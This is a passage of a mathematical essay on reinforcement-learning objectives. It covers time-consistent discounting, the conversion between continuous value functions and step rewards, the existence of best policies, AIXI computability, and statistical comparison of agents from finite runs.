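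A fixed horizon does, however, make some methods possible. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that always predicts its rewards over the same number of future steps. Their proof that the agent eventually acts almost optimally covers geometric weights and any others for which the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below some λ < 1. From then on, the remaining weight shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, so the effective horizon is at most ln e / ln λ, rounded up. Weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) do not qualify, because the ratio of each weight to the previous one approaches 1.

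### Weights that keep an agent to its plans

An agent whose horizon grows with age can keep its preferences as long as the relative weights of any two future steps stay the same as those steps come closer.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a person's preference changes as the payments get closer. The person chooses between $1 at some time and $1.10 one step later. Suppose that a reward with a delay of k steps has weight 1/(1 + k), a form of hyperbolic discounting. If the first payment is available now, it is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.55, so the person takes the $1. If the first payment is 365 steps away, the values are about 0.00273 and 0.00300, so the person plans to wait for the $1.10. But when the first payment becomes available, they take the $1.

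Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, find exactly which weights prevent such reversals. The agent may use a different list of weights at each step. Its later choices agree with its earlier plans in every environment if and only if the list at each step k is the original list, from step k onwards, multiplied by some positive number.

Multiplying all the weights by one number cannot change which policy is best, so such lists are consistent. Conversely, suppose that the ratio between two weights changes. At step 1, a reward at some later step counts half as much as an equal reward at an earlier step, but by step k it counts 0.8 times as much. If the agent can have either 0.65 at the earlier step or 1 at the later one, at step 1 it plans to take the 0.65, because the later reward is worth only 0.5 in the same units. At step k the later reward is worth 0.8, so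 the agent switches to it.

Any list of weights attached to step numbers is therefore consistent, including 1/(t(t + 1)). If the weights instead depend only on the delay from the present, they are consistent only if moving forward one step multiplies every weight by the same factor. Each weight is then a fixed multiple of the one before, so the weights must be geometric, and 1/(t(t + 1)) is inconsistent when t is the delay. An agent that maximises one fixed value function over whole histories avoids this problem because its weights do not shift as the present moves forward.

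Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) observed the difference in simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. At each step, their agent could take a reward of 4 immediately or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row. With geometric weights, it always kept to the plan it had made one step earlier. With one hyperbolic setting, it planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the large reward next. It never started, and after 200 steps it had earned 792, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always pursued the large reward.

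Using a cutoff as a moving window can also make an agent inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter give an example much like *late button*, in which stopping earns 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and so on. Their agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and none to anything later. At every step it prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and earns nothing. A longer window does not help, because stopping at the last step in the window always earns the most.

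Cutting off weights is much safer when they have a finite sum. Suppose an agent looks only N steps ahead at each step but otherwise keeps its original weights. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent loses at most about the combined weight of steps N to 2N by changing its plans, when the loss is measured with the shortened list of weights it starts with. The steps missing from that list can add at most w(N) to the loss. For g = 0.99 and N = 459, each of these two amounts is about 0.01, so the agent loses at most about 2% of the range of values.

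## Turning a value function into step-by-step rewards, and back

Most learning algorithms need rewards that arrive step by step, whereas a value function scores a whole history. In a call for fellowship applications, Dovetail (2025), a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, suggested a project on exactly when the two are compatible. In a comment under the call, Wyeth wrote that using rewards "is about the same as assuming a continuous utility function". With finitely many actions and observations, this is exactly right if the rewards are bounded, their weights have a finite sum, and each reward may depend on the whole history so far.

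### From rewards to a value function

Let the reward rₜ depend on the first t steps of a history, and give it a weight cₜ of at least zero. The value of the history is

U(h) = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

Suppose that the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by D and that the weights have a finite sum. The first n steps fix the first n rewards, so w(n) is at most D times the sum of the weights after step n. That sum falls to zero as n grows, so U is continuous. Wyeth and Hutter note the same result for rewards that arrive as part of each observation.

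Rewards that depend on the whole prefix are common in the literature. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with geometric weights. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives every prefix a score between 0 and 1 and allows any weights with a finite sum. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) discusses reward machines, which use a small automaton to track what has happened. A reward machine could, for example, reward the agent for reaching a goal only if it has not walked through fire on the way.

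The result fails for unbounded rewards. If the first press of the button earns a reward of 2ᵗ when it happens at step t, and step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, then the first press adds exactly 1 to the value whenever it happens. The resulting value function is *ever pressed*, which is not continuous.

### From a value function to rewards

Now suppose that U is continuous and that there are finitely many actions and observations. We first give every prefix p a provisional score V(p), which is the value of the history that starts with p and then repeats one fixed action-observation pair forever. If p has length n, V(p) is within w(n) of the value of every history that starts with p.

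The rewards come from two steps.

1. Choose payment times n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … such that w(n₁) is at most 1/2, w(n₂) at most 1/4, w(n₃) at most 1/8, and so on. These times exist because w(n) falls to zero.
2. At n₁, pay the provisional score of the prefix. At each later payment time, pay the change in the provisional score since the last payment. Pay nothing at any other step.

The first k rewards add up to the provisional score of the first nₖ steps, because the earlier scores cancel. This total is within 2⁻ᵏ of U(h), so the infinite sum of rewards is exactly U(h).

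We still have to write each payment as a bounded reward times a weight. The second payment is the difference between the values of two histories that share their first n₁ steps, so its size is at most 1/2. Similarly, the size of the third is at most 1/4, the fourth at most 1/8, and so on. We therefore give the steps where payments occur the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 2, and give every other step the weight 0. Dividing each payment by its weight gives rewards between −1 and 1, except perhaps for the first, which is bounded because U is.

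For example, let *early button* have the value 1/n if the agent first presses the button at step n, and 0 if it never does. After n steps without a press, the value can still be as low as 0 or as high as 1/(n + 1), so w(n) = 1/(n + 1) and the payment times can be 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Suppose the agent first presses at step 5. If the provisional score assumes the agent will never press, the payments are 0 at step 1, 0 at step 3 and 1/5 at step 7. If it assumes the agent will press at the next step, the payments at those steps are 1/2, −1/4 and −1/20. Both lists add up to 1/5.

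The gaps between rewards are necessary here. Giving a weighted reward of 1/t as soon as the agent presses would also produce the right total, but if unweighted rewards can be no larger than M, step t would need a weight of at least 1/(Mt), and such weights have an infinite sum. Delaying the reward lets several steps share one weight. A press at step 4, 5, 6 or 7 leads to a single weighted reward of at most 1/4 at step 7, whereas immediate rewards would need separate weights proportional to 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7.

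When there are infinitely many possible observations, the construction requires U to be bounded and w(n) to fall to zero, which continuity alone does not guarantee. Every function built from bounded rewards and weights with a finite sum meets both requirements.

Yang and colleagues use a version with a single reward to show that an agent can learn to pursue any continuous objective. They choose a step H at which w(H) is at most e, give the provisional score as the reward at that step, and give no reward before it. The total reward is then within e of U(h), so an optimal policy for this reward falls at most 2e short of the best achievable value. They treat every prefix as a separate state so they can apply an existing learning algorithm for problems with a fixed last step.

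Using whole prefixes as states makes the number of states grow exponentially with prefix length. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest memory sufficient for a problem with a last step. Two prefixes that end in the same physical state can be merged if they are equally good under every common plan for the future, and if this stays true after any common next step. In *early button*, if each step is a press or a wait, there are 1,024 prefixes of length ten. Only the step of the first press matters, so eleven memory states are enough, including one for no press yet.

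### When the discount factor is fixed

The construction above chooses weights to suit the value function. If the designer has already fixed the weights at gᵗ, bounded rewards can reproduce U only if w(n) is at most some constant C times gⁿ, because the total weight after step n is a constant multiple of gⁿ. This condition is also sufficient. We can set the reward at step t to the change in the provisional score divided by gᵗ. That change is at most w(t − 1), so the reward is at most C/g. *Early button* fails the condition for every g below 1, because 1/(n + 1) shrinks more slowly than any geometric sequence.

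A weaker kind of conversion allows unbounded rewards and requires only that they rank policies as U does in one given environment. It defines the reference value of a prefix as the expected value of U if the agent follows a reference policy from then on. The reward at each step is the change in this reference value.

This always works if the interaction has a known last step. By that step the reference value equals the actual value, so the rewards add up to U minus the reference value at the start. That starting value is the same for every policy.

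When a history has no last step, the value function U must also asymptotically ignore the future. This means that after any prefix of length m, the expected values of any two policies differ by less than f(m), where f(m) falls to zero as m grows. The reward at step m is then the change in the reference value, divided by gᵐ to cancel the discount.

If we add up the agent's expected discounted rewards from step m + 1 to step n under any policy, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected reference value at step n minus the reference value at step m. Switching from the agent's policy to the reference policy at step n changes the expected value by less than f(n). As n grows, the sum therefore approaches the expected value of the agent's policy minus the reference value at step m. That reference value does not depend on the agent's policy, so the rewards rank policies exactly as U does.

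These rewards can be unbounded even when U is bounded. Suppose a press at step i adds bⁱ to the value, with b between 0 and 1, and the reference policy never presses. The press then changes the reference value by bⁱ and earns a reward of (b/g)ⁱ.

- If b = g, every press earns 1, and this is ordinary discounted reward.
- If b = 0.9 and g = 0.99, the rewards shrink, and a press at step 100 earns about 0.00007.
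- If b = 0.99 and g = 0.9, the rewards grow without limit, and a press at step 100 earns about 13,800, even though no history is worth more than 99.

If each press instead adds 1/i², the rewards are unbounded for every g below 1.

In the third case, an evaluator who uses the discount factor to find a cutoff could set it too early. For g = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1% of the range, the geometric formula gives 44 steps, but that formula requires bounded rewards. After 44 steps, 64% of the weight in U remains, and the correct cutoff is 459 steps.

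### How this condition differs from continuity

A continuous value function asymptotically ignores the future in every environment. After a prefix of length m, the expected values of any two policies differ by at most w(m).

The converse is false. Suppose a fair coin determines whether each observation is 0 or 1, whatever the agent does, and U is the long-run average of the observations. This average is 1/2 with probability 1, so every policy has the same expected value and U asymptotically ignores the future. But w(n) is 1 for every n, as with *long-run average reward*. The construction gives a reward of zero at every step. These rewards correctly rank all policies as equal, but they do not reproduce the values of individual histories.

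Whether the condition holds also depends on the environment. If each observation instead repeats the agent's latest action, the agent controls the long-run average, so its future policy always matters. The weaker condition is enough for an evaluator who knows the environment and only wants to rank policies. An evaluator who wants a score for each run, or expects the environment to change, needs continuity.

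### Value functions that fail both conditions

A value function can fail both conditions and still have an exact reward. *Never pressed*, which meets only half of the continuity condition, is an example. But the construction does not produce an exact reward for it if the reference policy always presses. Every prefix then has reference value 0, because a press has either already happened or will happen at the next step. All the rewards are zero, even though a policy of never pressing has value 1.

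With a different reference policy, rewards can express this value function. If the reference policy never presses, the reference value is 1 until the first press and 0 afterwards. The only reward is then −1/gᵐ for a first press at step m, which discounting turns into −1. The total is U − 1 for every history, so these rewards rank policies correctly in every environment. However, they are unbounded. With g = 0.9, the penalty is about 2.9 at step 10 and about 37,600 at step 100. Bounded rewards whose weights have a finite sum could not do the same, because they would make the value function continuous, which it is not.

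*Long-run average reward* cannot be converted exactly into step-by-step rewards, even unbounded ones. Suppose it could, so that for every history the new rewards added up to the long-run average of the original rewards. If the original rewards were 1 forever, the running total of the new rewards would approach 1, so at some step it would exceed 2/3. If the original rewards then changed to 0 forever, the running total would approach 0, so it would later fall below 1/3. Switching back to 1 at that point, and repeating this forever, produces a history for which the running total never converges, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any prefix-independent value function that doesn't give all histories the same value.

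| Value function | Bounded rewards | Rewards of any size | Weighted payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | yes | yes | gᵗrₜ at each step t |
| Early button | yes | yes | 1/n, at the first payment time from step n onwards |
| Late button | no | yes | 1 − 1/n at a first press at step n |
| Ever pressed | no | yes | 1 at the first press |
| Never pressed | no | yes | 1 at the start, −1 at the first press |
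| Long-run average | no | no | none |

The middle two columns show whether an exact reward exists for some weights with a finite sum.

### What the axioms add

Other researchers start with preferences and study what must be true of them for rewards to exist. They usually begin with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four conditions on choices between gambles. Preferences that satisfy all four match the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms is called continuity, but it concerns small changes in probabilities rather than histories that agree for a long time, so even *never pressed* satisfies it.

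*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) adds three axioms for choices over time. It defines preferences over pairs consisting of a starting state and a policy.

- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Taking an action does not change how the agent ranks the policies that it could follow afterwards.
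- **Horizon continuity.** If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

If a value function is continuous over histories, it is also horizon continuous, because policies that agree for n steps have expected values within w(n) of each other. *Never pressed* violates horizon continuity, because waiting n steps and then pressing is worth 0 for every n, but waiting forever is worth 1.

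Pitis uses these axioms to derive a utility equal to an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the expected utility of what follows. Both the reward and the factor may depend on the current state and action. The factor can exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. For example, factors that alternate between 2 and 0.25 halve the weight on future rewards every two steps. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a similar formula from related axioms, but puts a fixed upper limit on the factor.

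Pitis also shows that using a fixed discount factor can rank suboptimal agents wrongly. In the example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down but never climb. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. For any fixed factor, rewards that depend only on the current path and action can reproduce the value of optimal behaviour. But with those rewards and a factor of 0.9, staying on the high path gets a value of −30 and staying on the middle path gets −20, which reverses their order.

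In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work with preferences over finite histories. They point out that the four standard axioms already give a reward, which is the change in utility when the history grows by one step. This is the same idea as using the change in a provisional score as the reward, and the reward may again depend on the whole prefix. For a reward that depends only on the latest action-observation pair, they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding a pair to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the pair.

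They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function u with

u(pair, then history) = r(pair) + γ(pair) × u(history)

Because the factor may equal 1, the theorem also covers undiscounted totals and average rewards. Bowling and colleagues compare policies without assigning a number to an infinite history. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high at every step from some point onwards. This rule therefore does not rank two policies that overtake each other forever. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call the rule one natural choice among others and suspect that researchers have explored only a small part of the possibilities.

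The fifth axiom limits how much of the past a reward must depend on, which is separate from continuity. *Never pressed* satisfies it, with a reward of −1 and a factor of 0 for a press, and a reward of 0 and a factor of 1 for a wait. *Early button* is continuous but violates it. Adding a wait at the beginning leaves the value of a history with no press at 0, so the reward for that wait must be 0. But the same wait lowers the value from 1 to 1/2 if the first press was at step 1, which requires a factor of 1/2, and from 1/2 to 1/3 if it was at step 2, which requires a factor of 2/3.

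## Making sure a best policy exists

Evaluators often measure an agent by how far it falls short of the best policy, which assumes that there is one. *Late button* has no best policy. Its value is 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses the button at step n and 0 if it never does, so pressing one step later is always better. A policy's expected value can be as close to 1 as we like but can't reach it, even if the policy randomizes, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

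### An agent that keeps its options open

Suppose an agent acts forever and chooses one action at a time. For each available action, it finds the least upper bound of the expected value over all policies that take that action now. It then takes the action with the highest bound.

With *late button*, pressing is worth 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, and 0.999 at step 1,000. At every step, the value the agent could still get by waiting has an upper limit of 1, which is more than pressing is worth. The agent therefore always waits and gets 0, even though no single wait lowers that limit.

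Two terms used by Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* help explain this failure. A policy is thrifty if its actions never give up achievable value. It is equalizing if the achievable value it has not yet collected shrinks to zero on average. A policy is best exactly when it is both. Waiting forever is thrifty, but it is not equalizing because it never collects the value. Pressing at step 1,000 is equalizing, but it is not thrifty because it gives up 0.001.

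### Why continuity is enough

If U is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists in every environment. The proof resembles the earlier proof that the space of histories is compact.

A deterministic policy assigns an action to each prefix, and we can number all the prefixes because there are finitely many of each length. We take an infinite sequence of policies whose expected values approach the supremum. We then choose an action for each prefix in turn, as the earlier proof chose each step of a history. This gives a limit policy and a subsequence such that, for any n, all but finitely many policies in the subsequence act exactly as the limit policy does for the first n steps.

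Policies that agree for n steps have expected values within w(n) of each other. Since w(n) falls to zero, the expected values along the sublist approach the expected value of the limit policy. They also approach the upper limit, so the limit policy's expected value equals that upper limit.

In *late button*, the policies that press at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on converge to the policy that never presses. Their values approach 1, but the limit policy has value 0, because w(n) stays at 1.

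Allowing randomized policies does not change the result. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that they also form a compact space, in which policies converge when their action probabilities converge after each prefix. A randomized policy cannot beat the best deterministic one, because its expected value is an average of the values of deterministic policies.

Continuity also ensures that the agent that decides one step at a time achieves the upper limit on value. That agent is thrifty, so after n steps the average value it can still achieve equals the original upper limit. The value it actually gets differs from this by at most w(n), which falls to zero as n grows, so it must equal the upper limit.

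For example, we can make *late button* continuous by multiplying the value of a first press at step n by 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 then lowers the multiplier by 1% but raises the undiscounted value from 1 − 1/n to 1 − 1/(n + 1). The discounted value rises until step 10, is the same at step 11, and falls after that, so pressing at either step is best, with a value of about 0.822.

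The result needs finitely many actions. If the agent itself picks the whole number k in the earlier example with values of 1 − 1/k, it has no best policy, even though w(1) is 0.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the compactness proof for weighted sums of rewards. The proof works in every environment when the weights have a finite sum. They also try to cover weights with an infinite sum by assuming that each policy's expected value after step t falls to zero as t grows.

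This assumption is too weak. *Late button* satisfies it if every step has weight 1 and the only reward is 1 − 1/n for a first press at step n, because a policy has nothing left to collect once it has pressed, and one that never presses collects nothing. But the proof compares one policy with others that agree with it for longer and longer, so it needs a single step after which the remaining value is small for all policies, and *late button* has no such step.

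### A closed set of values is not enough

Requiring the set of values to be closed would rule out *late button*, whose values approach 1 without reaching it, but it would not guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose that pressing the button at step n turns on a light with probability 1 − 1/n, and only the first press has any effect. A history is worth 1 if the light ever comes on and 0 otherwise.

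This function, which we can call *light on*, takes only the values 0 and 1, so its set of values is closed and bounded. But a policy that first presses at step n has an expected value of 1 − 1/n, and one that never presses has an expected value of 0. These are the same numbers as for *late button*, so the set of expected values is not closed, and again no policy is best.

Whether a best policy exists depends on the environment as well as the value function. If the light came on with probability 0.7 at every step, pressing immediately would be a best policy. The version with no best policy needs infinitely many states, because the chance of success depends on the step number. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) notes that an agent trying to reach a target may have no best policy when there are infinitely many states, even if each state leads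 to only finitely many others. However, for every positive tolerance, some policy has a chance of success within that tolerance of the upper limit. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) points out that a best policy for reaching a target always exists when there are finitely many states.

A best policy can also exist with infinitely many states if the agent cannot wait forever. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this for an agent that tries to reach a target before extinction, assuming that every policy eventually leads to one or the other and that some technical conditions hold. Suppose the agent faces a 1% risk of extinction after each step it waits. A policy that first presses at step n turns on the light with probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 1/n). This is the same formula as for the discounted *late button*, so pressing at step 10 or 11 is again best.

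### Upper semicontinuity

For a best policy to exist, the value function needs only to be upper semicontinuous, which is a weaker condition than continuity. This means that the value of a history is never below the limit of the values of histories that converge to it, so value can jump up in the limit but not down.

*Never pressed* meets this condition. Histories in which the agent first presses later and later are all worth 0, and they converge to the history in which it never presses, which is worth 1. *Ever pressed* does not meet the condition, because it assigns 1 to the same histories and 0 to their limit.

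If U is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists in every environment. To prove this, let the ceiling of a prefix be the least upper bound of the values of all histories that begin with it. As a history unfolds, the ceilings of its prefixes never rise, and upper semicontinuity ensures that they converge to the history's value.

Now consider the agent that decides one step at a time.

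1. It is thrifty, so after n steps the average value it can still achieve equals the original upper limit.
2. No policy can achieve more than the ceiling of the current prefix, so the average ceiling after n steps is at least the original upper limit.
3. As n grows, the ceilings fall to the values of the histories. Because U is bounded, the average ceiling also falls to the expected value of U.

The agent's expected value is therefore at least the upper limit, and it cannot be more. So under this condition, an agent that always keeps its best option open also achieves that option's value. Boundedness ensures that every policy has a finite expected value, which de Blanc's theorem shows is not guaranteed without it.

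| Value function | Upper semicontinuous | Best policy in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | yes | yes |
| Never pressed | yes | yes |
| Ever pressed | no | yes |
| Late button | no | no |
| Light on | no | no |
| Long-run average | no | no |

*Ever pressed* shows that the condition is not necessary, since pressing at step 1 is always best. For *long-run average*, an environment can give no reward before the first press and, if that press comes at step n, make every later reward 1 with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise 0. The expected long-run average is then 1 − 1/n, so pressing later is always better and no best policy exists, as in *late button*.

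Grand-Clément uses upper semicontinuity for an agent that does not know which of several environments it faces. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected discounted reward across these environments. In each environment, the expected reward depends continuously on the policy. The lowest of many continuous functions may not be continuous, but it is always upper semicontinuous, so some policy has the highest score. With finitely many states and actions, this argument holds for any set of transition probabilities, closed or not.

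The best policy may need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses between two actions on every second step. One action leads to a reward of 1 at the next step and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, it can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gives an expected discounted reward of about 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. If it tosses a coin only the first time and then uses what it has learned, it gets about 4.29. The existence proofs cover policies with memory, but they do not show how much memory the best one needs.

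### Histories that stop

Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that does not know its environment. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The original AIXI maximizes expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace this total with any continuous, non-negative value function, and use compactness to prove that a best policy still exists.

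AIXI considers some programs that stop making predictions after finitely many steps, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. For such a program, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. The expected value then depends on how we treat the missing probability.

On the "death" reading, the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, so the value function must also assign a value to every finite history. On the ignorance reading, the program just doesn't specify what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter use the lowest expected value over all the ways of distributing that probability among the continuations. This is the same as giving each finite history the value of its worst continuation.

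If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings agree for discounted reward, because the worst continuation gives 0 reward forever and so adds nothing, just like death. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a "perilous" environment in which the readings differ. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

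Always choosing 1 is safe and is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so on the death reading its policy is worth

2 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 2/3

The safe policy is therefore better. The policies rank the other way around on the ignorance reading. Every possible reward is 1 or 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. Let v be the value of always choosing 2.

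- With probability 1/2, the agent gets a reward of 2 with weight 1/2 and then faces the same situation with half the weight, for a value of 1 + v/2.
- With probability 1/2, the prediction is missing, and the worst continuation is worth 1.

So v = ½(1 + v/2) + ½, which gives v = 4/3. Always choosing 1 is still worth 1, so the risky policy is now better.

On the death reading, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. If we subtract 1 from every reward, always choosing 1 is worth 0 and always choosing 2 is worth 1/3, so the risky policy becomes better on this reading too. Before the subtraction, death took away a reward of at least 1 at each later step, but now that reward may be 0. On the ignorance reading, the subtraction lowers both values by 1, so their order doesn't change. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, likewise say that shifting rewards leaves the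 best policies unchanged if the environment's probabilities are complete.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The worst-continuation rule can be very harsh because it treats a history that breaks off as though the worst possible future had followed, when ending might be much better than that future. An evaluator who knows that an agent can be switched off should probably assign values to finite histories directly.

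Continuity requires the value of stopping after n steps to approach the value of the full infinite history as n grows. Discounted reward meets this requirement if a stopped history keeps the rewards it has collected. A fixed penalty for stopping violates it, because the penalty is the same however late the agent stops. A value function with such a penalty can still be upper semicontinuous, since the value only jumps up when the agent never stops, and a best policy then exists.

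A fixed bonus for stopping is more dangerous. Suppose an agent earns a discounted reward of 1 at every step and can choose when to stop. Stopping one step later always adds a little reward and keeps the bonus, but an agent that never stops never gets the bonus, so there is no best policy, as with *late button*.

### Finding the best policy

None of these existence proofs gives a practical way to calculate the best policy or its value. On the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate the best achievable value from below. They assume that the value function is continuous and non-negative, and that a program can approximate both that function and the environment's probabilities from below.

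The program takes longer and longer prefixes and gives each one the value of its worst continuation. It does this for more and more policies in parallel and keeps the highest expected value found so far. As it computes the probabilities more precisely, its estimate can only rise, because it had already counted any probability not yet assigned at the worst possible value.

The method can fail under the death reading when rewards are negative. If stopping has value 0 and continuing has value -1, then discovering that the interaction is likely to continue lowers the estimate.

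Even when the method works, it gives no upper bound on the best policy's value. An evaluator who stops the program early might know that this value is at least 0.6, but not whether it is 0.61 or 0.99. This makes the method much less useful for measuring how far an agent falls short of the best policy.

Choosing the best actions is harder still. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable, which means that no program can eventually settle on its actions, even if it can revise its answers indefinitely. One reason is that recognizing an exact tie can require infinite precision. In the discounted *late button*, pressing at step 10 is exactly as good as waiting until step 11, but no one could confirm this from estimates of the two values, however precise.

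An agent that accepts any action within a small tolerance of the best does not need to detect ties. Leike and Hutter show that a near-best version of AIXI is limit computable, provided that expected value is defined by counting rewards as they arrive, without assuming that the agent survives forever. If the environment is known and computable, a program can compute a near-best policy outright. A near-best policy may therefore be the realistic target even when a best one exists.

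### Committing to a near-best policy

When no best policy exists but the upper limit is finite, an agent can choose a tolerance e above zero and commit at the start to a policy within e of the upper limit. The definition of an upper limit guarantees that such a policy exists. For *late button* and e = 0.001, the agent can commit to pressing at step 1,000, which is worth 0.999. An evaluator can also measure other agents against the upper limit of 1, but shouldn't expect any agent to reach it.

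A smaller tolerance e always gives a better policy, so no tolerance is best. The agent or its designer has to choose one, perhaps the smallest difference that matters in practice.

Replanning at every step can undo the commitment, just as a moving window did earlier. If the agent always plans to press 1,000 steps later, every plan is within 0.001 of the upper limit, but the agent never presses and gets 0. Making the tolerance smaller at each step does not help, because the agent loses nothing by any single wait, only by never carrying out a plan.

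Philosophers have studied the same difficulty. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls it discontinuity at infinity, meaning that a sequence of choices, each apparently reasonable, converges to a choice worth much less than the limit of their values. Its main example, Satan's apple, comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She can eat any finite number without penalty, and eating one more slice is always better, whatever she does with the others. But eating infinitely many is a disaster, because she is then expelled from the Garden of Eden.

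If Eve could bind herself to a plan, she could take a million slices and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. An evaluator can leave the dispute open, because an agent's value depends on the policy it actually follows, including any reconsidering it does at each step.

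An agent can bind itself to a plan but still switch if another plan would raise its expected value by more than e. In *late button*, an agent that plans to press at step 1,000 and uses e = 0.001 never switches, because no delay can gain that much.

The rule also works more generally. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1. New observations may raise or lower the expected value of the current plan, but on average they leave it unchanged. Each change of plan raises the expected value by more than e. The average number of changes is therefore at most 1/e. With probability 1, the agent eventually stops changing plans and carries one out, and its overall expected value is at least that of its first plan.

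## Comparing agents from finite runs

An evaluator comparing two agents under one continuous value function can often find the better agent from finite runs. Stopping a run early leaves out some value, and averaging a limited number of runs adds sampling error. The evaluator should name a winner only if the measured gap between the agents is larger than the sum of the two errors.

1. Choose a tolerance e and find its cutoff n, so that w(n) is at most e.
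2. Run each agent N times from a fresh start, for n steps each time.
3. Score each run by the lowest value its history could still have. If rewards can always be 0 and are never negative, this is the total from the counted steps.
4. Average each agent's scores, and find a margin s such that both averages are very probably within s of their expected values.
5. Name a winner only if the averages differ by more than w(n) + 2s.

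The truncation error w(n) appears only once because it can make a score too low but never too high. The sampling errors can have opposite signs, so they count twice.

### A worked example

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have geometric weights that sum to 1, with g = 0.99. The evaluator runs each of two agents 10,000 times for 600 steps. The truncation error is at most 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024.

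Hoeffding's inequality gives the sampling error. For N independent numbers between 0 and 1, the average is at least s away from its expected value with probability at most 2exp(−2Ns²). To be 95% confident in both averages at once, we allow each a 2.5% chance of failing. Setting the bound equal to 0.025 gives

s = √(ln 80 / (2N)) = √(4.382 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0148

The measured gap must therefore exceed 0.0024 + 2 × 0.0148, or about 0.032. If the agents average 0.70 and 0.66, the first is better, and the true difference is between 0.008 and 0.072. If they average 0.70 and 0.68, the evaluator can't tell which is better, but the true difference is between −0.012 and 0.052. The comparison is guaranteed to identify the better agent at this confidence level only if the true difference is above 0.064.

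Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the averages lowers the total sampling error from 0.0296 to 0.0192, because the two averages are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. The required gap is then about 0.022.

Testing both agents on the same random draws can make the comparison more precise. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, do this when they compare agents across randomly generated environments, so that neither agent wins by drawing easier ones. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If the agents' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, pairing the runs cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth. Without pairing, the same reduction would take five times as many runs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance, so the evaluator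 needs a margin that does to benefit from pairing.

### Long runs and many runs

The example uses six million steps per agent. The evaluator could divide the same number of steps differently.

| Steps per run | Runs per agent | Truncation error | Sampling error, both agents | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100,000 | 0.547 | 0.009 | 0.557 |
| 300 | 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.070 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
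| 1,200 | 5,000 | 0.000006 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 6,000,000 | 1 | 0 (almost exactly) | 2.960 | 2.960 |

Runs of about 600 steps are nearly optimal here. A single long run is useless because it requires a gap of 2.96, and no gap can exceed 1.

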